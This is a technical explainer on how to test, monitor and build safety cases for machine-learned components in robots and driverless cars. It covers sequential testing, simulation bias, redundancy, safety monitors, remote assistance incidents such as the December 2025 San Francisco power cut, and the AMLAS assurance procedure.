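A developer who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the new policy looks better will be wrong more often than the error rate of an ordinary statistical test implies, because each check is another chance for luck to look like an improvement. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence before stopping.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test that works like a series of bets on the new policy. The test starts with a score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

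1 + ξ × (new result − old result)

A result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ξ, a number from 0 to 1, is the size of the bet. With ξ at 0.5, the score rises by 50% when only the new policy succeeds, falls by 50% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The developer concludes that the new policy is better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore stop testing at any time without raising the risk of a false claim above 5%.

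The test can adjust ξ as it learns how much the policies differ, provided that it sets each bet before seeing the next result.

Snyder's team applied several sequential tests to results that the TRI LBM Team had already collected. Comparing two policies on five real-robot tasks had taken 500 trials. When results were scored only as success or failure, sequential tests would have needed 16% to 25% fewer trials. With partial credit for completing some of a task's steps, the reduction was about 45%, and in simulation about 70%. The reductions came from tasks where the two policies clearly differed. On the bicycle-rotor task, every test used all 50 trials per policy and still reached no decision.

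Partial credit also measures something slightly different from how often a policy finishes the job. A policy that usually completes five of six steps may score higher than one that either finishes or does nothing, even if the first policy finishes less often. The higher score may be the right guide for a developer choosing which design to improve, but a factory usually needs the job finished.

Sequential tests can save time on unreliable robots by ending as soon as there have been too many failures, but they cannot shorten the zero-failure runs in the first table. A robot that succeeds exactly 99.99% of the time has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a failure, so accepting a shorter run as proof would be wrong too often.

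### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials cost little, but their success rate can be far from the real robot's. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded at a task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 attempts on the real robot. Running a thousand more simulated attempts would have made the estimate from simulation more precise without correcting this error.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used *RoboLab*, a set of 120 simulated tasks, to test policies trained only on real-robot data, and found that their overall results correlated with those on a real-world benchmark. The simulator is therefore useful for deciding which policies to test on real robots, but the correlation does not make the simulated success rate on any one task a good estimate of the real one.

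A small number of paired trials can correct the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The developer recreates 50 of those scenes with a real robot, which succeeds in 74% of them, compared with 82% for the simulated robot. Subtracting the eight-point difference from the overall 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 72%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduces SureSim, a method of this kind that reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. Abuelsamen notes that such pairing doesn't reduce the number when simulated and real results are nearly unrelated, and helps only if the differences between them vary less than the real results do.

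If a policy succeeds half the time both in simulation and in reality, and there are enough simulated trials, pairing helps when the simulated and real results agree in more than 75% of scenes. At 80% agreement, it saves about a fifth of the real trials, and at 90%, about three-fifths. Below 75%, adding the simulated results in this way makes the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone.

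The paired scenes need to be representative. If the developer pairs only easy scenes because they are quick to set up, the correction can be wrong for hard ones. Pairing is also poor at finding rare failures, since 50 real trials will probably contain no error that happens once in 1,000 trials.

### Using prior knowledge

In a Bayesian analysis, the developer starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. The TRI LBM Team used a prior in which all success rates are equally likely, so their conclusions came almost entirely from the trials. A more informative prior can shorten a test considerably. For example, a developer who already has evidence equivalent to 200 million death-free miles needs only 75 million more to reach 275 million.

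The prior is hard to justify. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it five times as deadly as human drivers. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls from 10% to 0.8%. But if the flaw would make the car only 20% deadlier than human drivers, the same 50 million miles reduce its chance only to 5.8%. The first conclusion is stronger because it assumes that the car is either very good or very bad.

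A prior can come from tests of individual components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a network misclassifies inputs within many small regions of possible inputs, then weights each region by how often the network will encounter it in use. The result is the probability of an error on a random input, which can inform a prior for the whole machine. The estimate depends on accurate weights. If snow is twice as common in use as the developers assumed, errors in snow count for half as much as they should.

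### Counting near misses

Measuring the rate of events that are more common than deaths takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. If a car drove 3.9 million miles without an injury, that would show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Measuring its injury rate to within 20% would take 125 million miles. Near misses, such as hard braking to avoid a pedestrian, are even more common than injuries.

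Converting these counts into a death rate requires a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. Human drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death. If a driverless car has half as many injuries per mile as human drivers but twice as many deaths per injury, its death rate is the same as theirs. This could happen if the car avoids most low-speed collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Checking the ratio requires counting deaths, which the method was meant to avoid.

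The definition of a near miss also matters. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so a count of hard braking would leave out its most dangerous errors. Counting how often the car passes within a metre of someone at speed would include more of them.

### Simulating dangerous scenes more often

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, so a simulator that reproduces it faithfully spends nearly all its time on scenes where nothing could go wrong. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous scenes much more often than they occur on the road and then correcting for the difference.

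Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one such crash every ten million miles. Measuring the rate within about 20% would take about 100 crashes, or a billion miles of road driving. In simulation, 100,000 cut-ins would produce about as many crashes. Multiplying the crash probability per cut-in by the number of cut-ins per mile gives the crash rate per mile on the road. If the simulator makes the closest cut-ins ten times as common as they are in traffic, each crash in those cases counts as a tenth of a crash.

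The estimate depends on knowing how common each scene is. If sharp cut-ins happen every 5,000 miles instead of the assumed 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The simulator also has to reproduce what the sensors would detect and how other drivers would react, and errors in either can matter most in these close encounters.

The most serious weakness of simulation is that its estimated crash rate omits dangerous scenes nobody thought to simulate. Road driving can reveal such scenes, but it may take many millions of miles to encounter one.

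### When the software changes

All these methods assume that the machine in use is the one the developer tested. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. If an operator discarded all its evidence after each update, a fleet that drove four million miles a week without a death and received new software every week could show only that each version was at most about 70 times as deadly as human drivers.

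Discarding the whole test record after every update is usually too strict. If an update changes only the passengers' screen, and the screen cannot send commands to the brakes, the braking record remains valid. But retraining a neural network changes many of its parameters at once, and the developer cannot point to a separate part that controls braking and has stayed the same.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by comparing the old and new versions on recorded data. If both choose the same action in 99,900 of 100,000 difficult scenes, the old version's record is still relevant to those scenes, and engineers can examine the other 100 individually. However, the recordings contain only situations that earlier versions encountered. If the new version drives slightly closer to parked cars, it will encounter open doors from positions that do not appear in the recordings.

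Gao and colleagues point out that developers also need to recheck a simulator after updating a policy, even if the simulator has not changed, because the updated policy can reach situations outside the data used for the earlier check.

Operators can also release an update to part of the fleet and compare how often common events, such as hard braking, occur with the old and new versions. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, a million miles with each version produce about 1,000 hard-braking events each. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a 13% increase in the rate. The same test would probably not reveal a new fault that causes one crash every 50 million miles.

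A Bayesian analysis can keep old evidence but give it less weight after each software update. The size of this discount can determine whether a fleet ever passes the 275-million-mile test. If a fleet drives four million death-free miles a week and gets a software update every week, halving the weight of all earlier miles at each update limits its evidence to the equivalent of eight million miles. With a 2% discount, the limit is 200 million, which is still too low to pass. With a 1% discount, it is 400 million, which is enough. Deaths are too rare to show which discount is right, so the developer has to justify it by showing how much each update changed the car's behaviour.

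Restarting the tests is more often practical in factories, at least for ordinary failures. At one task a minute, 100 robots complete 30,000 tasks in five hours, so a developer can check a 99.99% success rate after every update if the robots share the same software and conditions. Injuries to workers are far too rare to check this way, even with 100 robots.

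## System designs that tolerate errors by learned components

Testing before release cannot show that a learned component fails rarely enough for the strictest safety targets, so engineers design the rest of the machine to keep the component's errors from doing harm. A backup component, a simple automatic check or a person on call can make the whole machine far more reliable than its learned parts. The improvement depends mainly on whether these safeguards fail at the same time as the learned component.

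### Redundancy and shared failures

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting pedestrians, one with a camera and one with radar, and brakes if either detects someone. Each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. The chance that both fail is then

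0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Almost all of these double misses come from the shared causes, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Cutting the shared part from 5% to 1% would reduce double misses to about one in 90,000.

Learned components that train on similar data may well share more than 5% of their failures, because the same rare cases are missing from their training data. They can also learn the same mistakes. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used background snow as evidence of a bear. Two networks trained on those photographs could both mistake a dog in the snow for a bear. If the image labels leave out half-hidden pedestrians, every network trained on those labels learns to ignore such pedestrians.

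Failures also coincide because some situations are hard for both channels. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each channel fails in 10% of those and never in the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail together once in a million. But even if they are independent only within the hard situations, both fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1).

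Using different kinds of sensor helps because radar works in the dark, where cameras work poorly, but neither can detect a child behind a parked van. Engineers can directly measure how often both sensors fail together if the rate is moderate. About 60,000 encounters without a joint failure would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in 20,000. A claim of one in a million would take three million encounters, and at much lower rates testing would take impractically long, as Butler and Finelli argued.

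If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If each channel wrongly reports a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, the car brakes needlessly in about one in 500. With three channels and a rule that two must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes, the rates of misses and false alarms both fall to about three in a million, but again only if the channels fail independently.

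### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Engineers can add a much simpler safety monitor and fallback to a learned controller instead of duplicating the controller. The controller chooses the machine's actions, the monitor checks them against a fixed rule, and the fallback takes over when an action breaks the rule. Because the monitor is small and has a written specification, engineers can verify it with conventional methods. If the controller issues a dangerous command once every ten hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to stop one in every 100,000 of these commands, a dangerous command gets through once every million hours.

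The laser scanner that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close is a monitor of this kind. Its rule is a minimum separation distance, which has to leave enough room for the arm to stop before the two meet:

S = vₚ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vₐ × tᵣ + d + c

Here vₚ is the speed of a person walking towards the arm and vₐ is the speed of the arm. The scanner and its controller take time tᵣ to react, and the arm then takes time tₛ to stop, during which it travels distance d. The margin c covers measurement errors and an outstretched hand, which a scanner at leg height does not detect.

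Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1 metre per second. The reaction takes 0.1 seconds and the stop 0.3 seconds, in which the arm travels 0.15 metres, and the margin is 0.9 metres. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.9 ≈ 1.8 metres

At half the speed, the arm stops in half the time and the distance shrinks to about 1.4 metres. Many such systems therefore slow the arm as someone approaches and stop it only if they keep coming. If a camera and a neural network replaced the scanner and took 0.5 seconds to react, the distance would grow to 2.8 metres, and the arm would stop for people who were just walking past.

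This calculation does not depend on the learned policy. Even if the policy chose the wrong movement every time, the arm would still stop, provided that ordinary control software enforces the speed limit of 1 metre per second.

A monitor gives much less protection if it depends on the same perception as the controller. Suppose a robot arm's controller issues 1,000 dangerous commands, 100 of them because a neural network overlooked a person. A monitor that uses a separate laser scanner can stop the arm in all 1,000 cases. A monitor that gets people's positions from the same network will miss the person in those 100 cases, even if its own code is perfect, so it can reduce the number of dangerous commands carried out at most tenfold.

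A monitor can easily check that a car's planned path avoids every object on its list of detected objects, but it won't check for a cyclist who is missing from that list. This is a bigger problem for cars than for factory arms. Designers can give the monitor its own radar and have it brake for anything solid ahead, but such a crude rule will also make the car brake for some harmless things, like a metal plate in the road.

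A monitor also misses any hazard that its rule leaves out. The scanner measures the worker's distance, but it cannot detect that the gripper is about to drop a heavy part on the worker's side of the bench. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that such systems are safe, divide the monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Their template also has developers list reasons to doubt that the guards together are sufficient, and answer each one.

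### Machines that cannot simply stop

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. For a fixed robot arm this is easy, because electricity holds its brakes open and springs close them when the power fails. Other machines have to keep working for a while to reach a safe state.

| Machine | Fallback | What has to keep working | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed robot arm | Cut the power | The brakes | Under a second |
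| Walking robot | Kneel or sit down | Joints, balance control and power | A few seconds |
| Car on a motorway | Pull onto the shoulder | Sensors, steering, brakes and power | About 30 seconds |
| Aircraft | Land at an airport | Most of the flight controls | Minutes to hours |

If a walking robot 1.7 metres tall takes 1.5 seconds to fall after its power is cut, a person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height gives a safe distance of about four metres, even without a safety margin, which would prevent people from working beside it. A robot that kneels instead of falling needs much less room, but its balance control, which in many humanoids is a learned policy, then becomes a safety function.

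A car may have to reach the shoulder of a motorway just after its main computer has failed. To find a gap in traffic and steer into it, the car needs a second computer with its own power supply and enough sensors to detect vehicles in the next lane.

The backup does not have to be extremely reliable, because it runs only briefly. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 30-second manoeuvre is about one in 1.2 million. Over a three-hour flight to the nearest airport, the chance would be one in 3,300, which is one reason large aircraft carry several backups for critical functions.

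The greater danger is that the backup has already failed without anyone noticing. If the car tests it every 100 hours, the chance that it is not working when needed averages one in 200. Testing it at the start of every one-hour trip lowers that chance to one in 20,000. For a car, frequent self-tests thus help far more than a better backup computer.

### Detecting failures as they happen

A separation monitor protects people but does not detect when a robot has stalled halfway through a task. Researchers have built failure detectors for such failures, and Sentinel, developed by Agia and colleagues, combines two of them.

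One detector checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. A policy might plan its next 16 movements, carry out eight and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time, measures how much the two sets differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold so that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below it, which keeps false alarms to about 5% as long as conditions match the practice runs.

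The other detector sends video of the robot to a vision-language model, which checks whether the task is progressing. It can detect when a robot is moving smoothly but doing the wrong thing. The researchers tested both detectors on ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
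| Comparing plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Judging video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Ten runs of each kind are too few to establish the rates. The true detection rate could be as low as 69% even though all ten failures were detected, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% with one false alarm in ten. The larger simulated tests show more clearly why Sentinel needs both detectors. When robots failed by making no progress, comparing plans detected only 44% of the failures, while the two detectors together caught 93%.

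Unfamiliar surroundings were a poor predictor of failure. When the researchers changed the size of a box that simulated robots had to close, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured the scene's unfamiliarity raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, while the best version of the plan comparison did so in 7% of them.

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how often the robot fails. In the box-closing test, Sentinel caught every erratic failure but raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. At these rates, a robot that attempts 480 tasks in a shift and succeeds in 95% of them would trigger 24 correct alarms and 59 false ones. If a remote worker checks each alarm for $0.42 and catching a failure saves $10, the checks would cost $35 and save $240. For a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time, they would cost $26 and save about $5. The break-even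 point is a success rate of about 99.4%, above which the detector would need a lower false-alarm rate to be worth using.

A missed failure that could injure someone costs much more than $10, and avoiding one might justify almost any number of false alarms. But Sentinel took nearly ten seconds on average to detect a failure of the chair robot, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second can hit someone long before that. Agia says Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, and does not guarantee that it will detect any given one. Sentinel can therefore supplement a separation monitor but not replace one.

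### Limits on the operating domain

Operators can also avoid errors by keeping the machine out of conditions it handles badly. Some limits are easy to enforce without machine learning, since satellite positioning shows whether a car is inside the permitted area and a clock shows whether it is night. Recognising fog or standing water usually takes cameras and a neural network, and the National Academies point out that such a detector makes errors of its own.

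Designers have to trade false alarms against failures to detect that the car has left its operating domain. Suppose one trip in 100 runs into fog too thick for the car, and a detector recognises 99% of such fog but also reports it on 2% of the other trips. In 10,000 trips, it stops the car correctly 99 times and needlessly 198 times, and misses the fog once.

Detecting things that nobody anticipated is harder. According to the committee, neural networks learn to represent only the image features that their training task requires. If every parcel in training had a matt surface, a network might not represent shininess, and so would not distinguish a shiny parcel from an ordinary one. Developers can test a detector on novelties they know about, but they cannot check before deployment whether future ones will resemble these.

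A machine can sometimes keep operating when it is uncertain. For example, the committee recommends that a car slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. At 60 miles per hour, the car would reach the object in less than four seconds. Halving the speed doubles the time available and cuts the braking distance to about a quarter.

An operator can also limit a whole fleet. In November 2026, Waymo suspended service in San Francisco after several of its robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The next week, the company stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m. on a Monday, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

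The second pause relied on a weather forecast and a human decision, so it would have worked even if no car could recognise deep water. It was also expensive. Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day each in February 2026, and at that rate, pausing 800 cars for a day cancels about 15,000 rides.

### How remote assistance works

When a driverless car cannot decide what to do, it can ask a remote human agent for help. Waymo says its agents answer specific questions rather than watch the cars continuously, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional, another robotaxi developer, said its car stops safely and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car checks its surroundings again before moving. If this fails, the car stays where it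 is and Motional may send someone to it.

Companies prefer to have remote agents advise the car rather than drive it, partly because of the communication delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, so an agent steering it remotely would be working from an outdated picture. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, but an operator can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and cannot exceed 10.

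The requests also show developers where the software needs work. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the number of requests has fallen.

Remote agents also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US transport safety board. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car can reject bad advice, but this is weak protection in such cases because the car requests advice when its own perception is uncertain.

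Remote assistance needs a fallback in case the connection fails. Motional and Nuro say their cars bring themselves to a safe state if this happens. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects that such plans assume the car can get off the road without the guidance it was waiting for.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and waiting cars blocked streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections.

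According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

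SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure matches the number of stops rather than the number of cars, which stopped about twice each on average. It includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so the number of stops at dark signals was lower.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff or emergency workers had to move more than 60 cars by hand. According to KQED, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the Waymo hotline meant for such emergencies.

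This was a common-cause failure that disabled both the primary system and its fallback. Hundreds of cars needed help at once for the same reason. The power cut also affected Waymo's facilities, and the resulting traffic made it harder for anyone to reach a stuck car.

Waits in such a system can rise sharply once requests exceed what the agents can handle. Suppose 400 cars each drive for two minutes between requests, and 35 agents each take 20 seconds to answer one. The agents can answer 105 requests a minute, but the cars would send about 170 if none had to wait. The queue grows until each car waits about a minute and a half. If the cars needed confirmation only half as often, they would send about 92 requests a minute and wait only a few seconds.

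Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge and said its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety agency, disagreed that the circumstances were unusual, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time" (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Koopman called the outage a preview of an earthquake. Their criticism is persuasive, because Waymo could not learn from smaller outages what would happen once requests exceeded the agents' capacity, but it could have estimated in advance when they would. An earthquake could also cut the phone networks, so that cars could not reach the agents.

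In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe fallback state. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that situation, answering requests in the order they arrive may be a poor strategy, because an agent who frees the car at the front of a jam can release several behind it.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there can cross dark intersections without asking an agent, according to a Waymo manager in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes a human check Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The cars now depend more on their own perception at intersections where other drivers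 may also be confused.

The change also addresses only one cause of mass stoppages. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock in July 2026 trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, and that they blocked traffic for hours. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the operator has to get cars off the road while they still have enough charge and a clear route out.

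## Building a safety case for a learned component

Backup sensors, monitors and remote staff reduce the harm from a learned component's errors, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the machine. A test score alone can't settle this. Suppose a neural network detects people in 99.9% of test images. The images may look nothing like the place where the machine will work, the missed 0.1% may all show people crouching, or the network may detect people too late for the machine to brake. The developers need to rule out all of these problems and explain in a safety case how they did so.

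### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For example, an imaginary driverless cart carries boxes around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second and uses a camera and a neural network to detect people in its way. Its developers' main claim is that the cart is acceptably safe in that warehouse. They support it with smaller claims, for instance that the network detects people early enough and that the brakes stop the cart within a metre. They keep dividing the claims until a test report or a calculation can support each one directly.

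Every claim also has a context, such as dry floors. If the floor gets wet, the brake tests are still accurate, but they no longer show that the cart stops in time. Many developers draw the argument as a diagram with separate symbols for contexts and assumptions, so reviewers can easily find what the argument depends on.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a procedure for building safety arguments for learned components. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each ends with a template argument that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues,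 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector.

The procedure mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples, so it fits a detector better than a policy learned by trial and error. It covers only the learned component, so the rest of the machine needs a separate safety argument.

Outsiders have also tried AMLAS. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car, and published the complete safety case for its pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. AMLAS calls for 34 items, including documents, data sets and test results, and the team produced all of them for a car that drives only on empty country roads in clear daylight.

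### Scoping

To scope the safety case, developers start from the hazards of the whole machine, a description of its surroundings, and the component's role. They have to show how much of the machine's safety depends on the component.

Suppose the warehouse operator accepts one collision per 100,000 hours of driving, because the cart is light and seldom causes more than bruises. About twice an hour, someone walks towards the cart without noticing it, so at most one in 200,000 of these encounters can end in a collision. If a separate laser scanner stops the cart for 99 of every 100 people the camera misses, the camera's detector can miss up to one person in 2,000. Without the scanner, it could miss only one in 200,000.

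This stage can fail if the earlier hazard analysis left something out. The AMLAS template includes the assumption that its input requirements are correct, and Paterson and colleagues leave the justification of that assumption to the safety case for the whole machine.

A safety case can also fail if developers copy its argument from a different machine. SMIRK assists a human driver, so its developers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated needless emergency braking as almost uncontrollable. They therefore designed SMIRK to reject any object that looks unfamiliar and to ignore that object in all later images. The same rule could be dangerous on a driverless cart, because one wrong rejection would make the detector ignore a person for the rest of the encounter.

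### Safety requirements

The second stage turns the component's share of the risk into requirements that engineers can measure, so "do not hit people" has to be restated as a distance, a delay and a number of missed images.

The calculation resembles the one for a robot arm's laser scanner. Suppose the cart moves at speed v = 2 metres per second and the person walks towards it at u = 1.6. The brakes take effect t = 0.3 seconds after the camera takes the decisive image, and then slow the cart by a = 2 metres per second every second. With a margin m of half a metre, the person must be at least this far away in that image:

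D = (v + u) × t + v² ÷ 2a + u × v ÷ a + m = 1.08 + 1 + 1.6 + 0.5 ≈ 4.2 metres

If the detector works at up to 6 metres, the cart and the person cover the remaining 1.8 metres in half a second. At ten images a second, the detector processes five images in that time. If it misses the person in all five, the cart stops too late.

Braking after a single detection would cause too many false alarms. If the detector reports a person who isn't there in one image in 1,000, the cart would stop needlessly 36 times an hour. The developers could make it brake only after detections in two successive images. If the detector misses one image in five, two successive detections always remain, but if it misses two, there may be none. The requirement then becomes:

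*In at least 1,999 of 2,000 encounters, the detector finds the person in two successive images before the distance falls below 4.2 metres.*

The margin also requires the detector to locate people to within half a metre, because the margin is too small for larger errors.

SMIRK has a similar requirement. Its detector processes ten images a second, and in 99% of runs of five successive images, it must find a pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four. By contrast, Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of images. If developers check this as an average over all signs, a detector could pass even if it misses one sign in 20 in every image, perhaps because of graffiti.

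Each translation of a requirement can lose part of its meaning. The York team next replaces its requirements on missed signs, false detections and position with a minimum of 0.90 on a single score that combines all three. A detector could reach 0.90 by placing boxes very accurately while missing too many signs, so the developers also have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees the original requirements are met. They can check a requirement by simulating a detector that only just meets it and counting the collisions.

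The requirement also needs a definition of a person. SMIRK's definition covers only upright people, so a detector could meet the requirement and still miss someone lying on the road. In a warehouse, the definition should include people kneeling at a low shelf or half hidden by a box.

Some hazards require changes to how the cart operates. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead, the cart cannot stop in time at full speed, even with a perfect detector. At half a metre per second, it can stop in about 1.6 metres, so it should slow down near corners. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the full-speed stopping distance grows to 6.8 metres, which is beyond the detector's range. The developers then have to lower the speed or exclude wet floors from the operating domain.

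### Data

From these requirements, the developers decide what data they need. AMLAS asks them to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

- **Relevant:** If the cart's camera sits 40 centimetres above the floor, photographs taken at head height are poor training data for it.
- **Complete:** The images need to cover every posture, distance and kind of lighting in the requirements, including people half hidden by racks.
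- **Accurate:** Someone has to mark the people in each image, including partly hidden ones, and a second person should check a sample.
- **Balanced:** Kneeling people need enough images of their own, even if they are rare in the warehouse.

Labels can matter as much as images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. They also describe a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, so its high overall accuracy was weak evidence of its accuracy for women.

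Completeness is the hardest property to achieve because conditions can occur in so many combinations. Five kinds of lighting, six postures, five distances and four degrees of concealment give 600 combinations, before counting clothing or dust on the lens. Borg and colleagues had 2,430 combinations for their pedestrian tests and chose 25 scenarios intended to cover every pair of conditions. This is efficient, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as when the pedestrian is a child, running and far away.

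Simulated data also have gaps. SMIRK's training and tests used eight human figures, and the objects that should not trigger braking were cubes, cones and other simple shapes. Passing those tests is little evidence of how the detector would respond to a plastic bag or a dog, a limitation that Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons.

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. The developers train on the first and compare candidate networks on the second. They do not use the third, because a separate team needs it for verification.

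### Training and verification

In the training stage, the developers record why they chose a type of network and its settings, and show that the chosen network meets the requirements on the second data set. They usually have to trade misses against false alarms. SMIRK's detector missed a pedestrian in 191 of about 140,000 test images and produced 711 false or badly placed boxes. A second network that rejected unfamiliar images cut the 711 boxes to 20 but caused 21 more misses. Whether this is an improvement depends on the hazards, so the developers should decide on the trade-off before they see the results.

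When a team picks the network with the best test score from many candidates, that network may also just have been lucky. Suppose the team trains 100 detectors that each miss one person in 500, four times the cart's limit, and tests each on 2,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one detector will miss nobody in the test by luck.

To guard against this, a separate verification team has to show that the finished network meets each requirement on examples that played no part in its development. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did the testing with figures of a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker, none of which appeared in the earlier datasets.

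The verification data should include more hard cases than normal use does. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest combining fog, low light and partly hidden signs. They also suggest proving mathematically how much fog the network tolerates before it gives wrong answers, and comparing that with the fog expected on the road. The proof covers only the images the team starts from and the kind of fog in its model.

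Under the rule from the testing section, the cart needs about 6,000 encounters without a miss to support the limit of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence. At one staged encounter a minute, that takes 100 hours. Testing is feasible only because the laser scanner provides most of the risk reduction. Supporting a limit of one in 200,000 would take 10,000 hours.

This stage fails if the test data are not really new. For example, a network tested on video frames that fall between those it trained on will get an inflated score. Borg and colleagues avoided this problem during development by keeping all frames from a video in the same set.

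### Deployment

In the last stage, the developers move the verified network onto the real machine. They have to show that all their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings still hold, and that someone will notice if one fails.

Small computers often store a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can change its outputs. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the hardware that the vehicle will use. The hardware's speed should be tested too. If the cart's computer adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, the cart and the person get 0.7 metres closer before braking begins, and the detector has three chances instead of five. It would then fail the requirement more often, even with the same accuracy.

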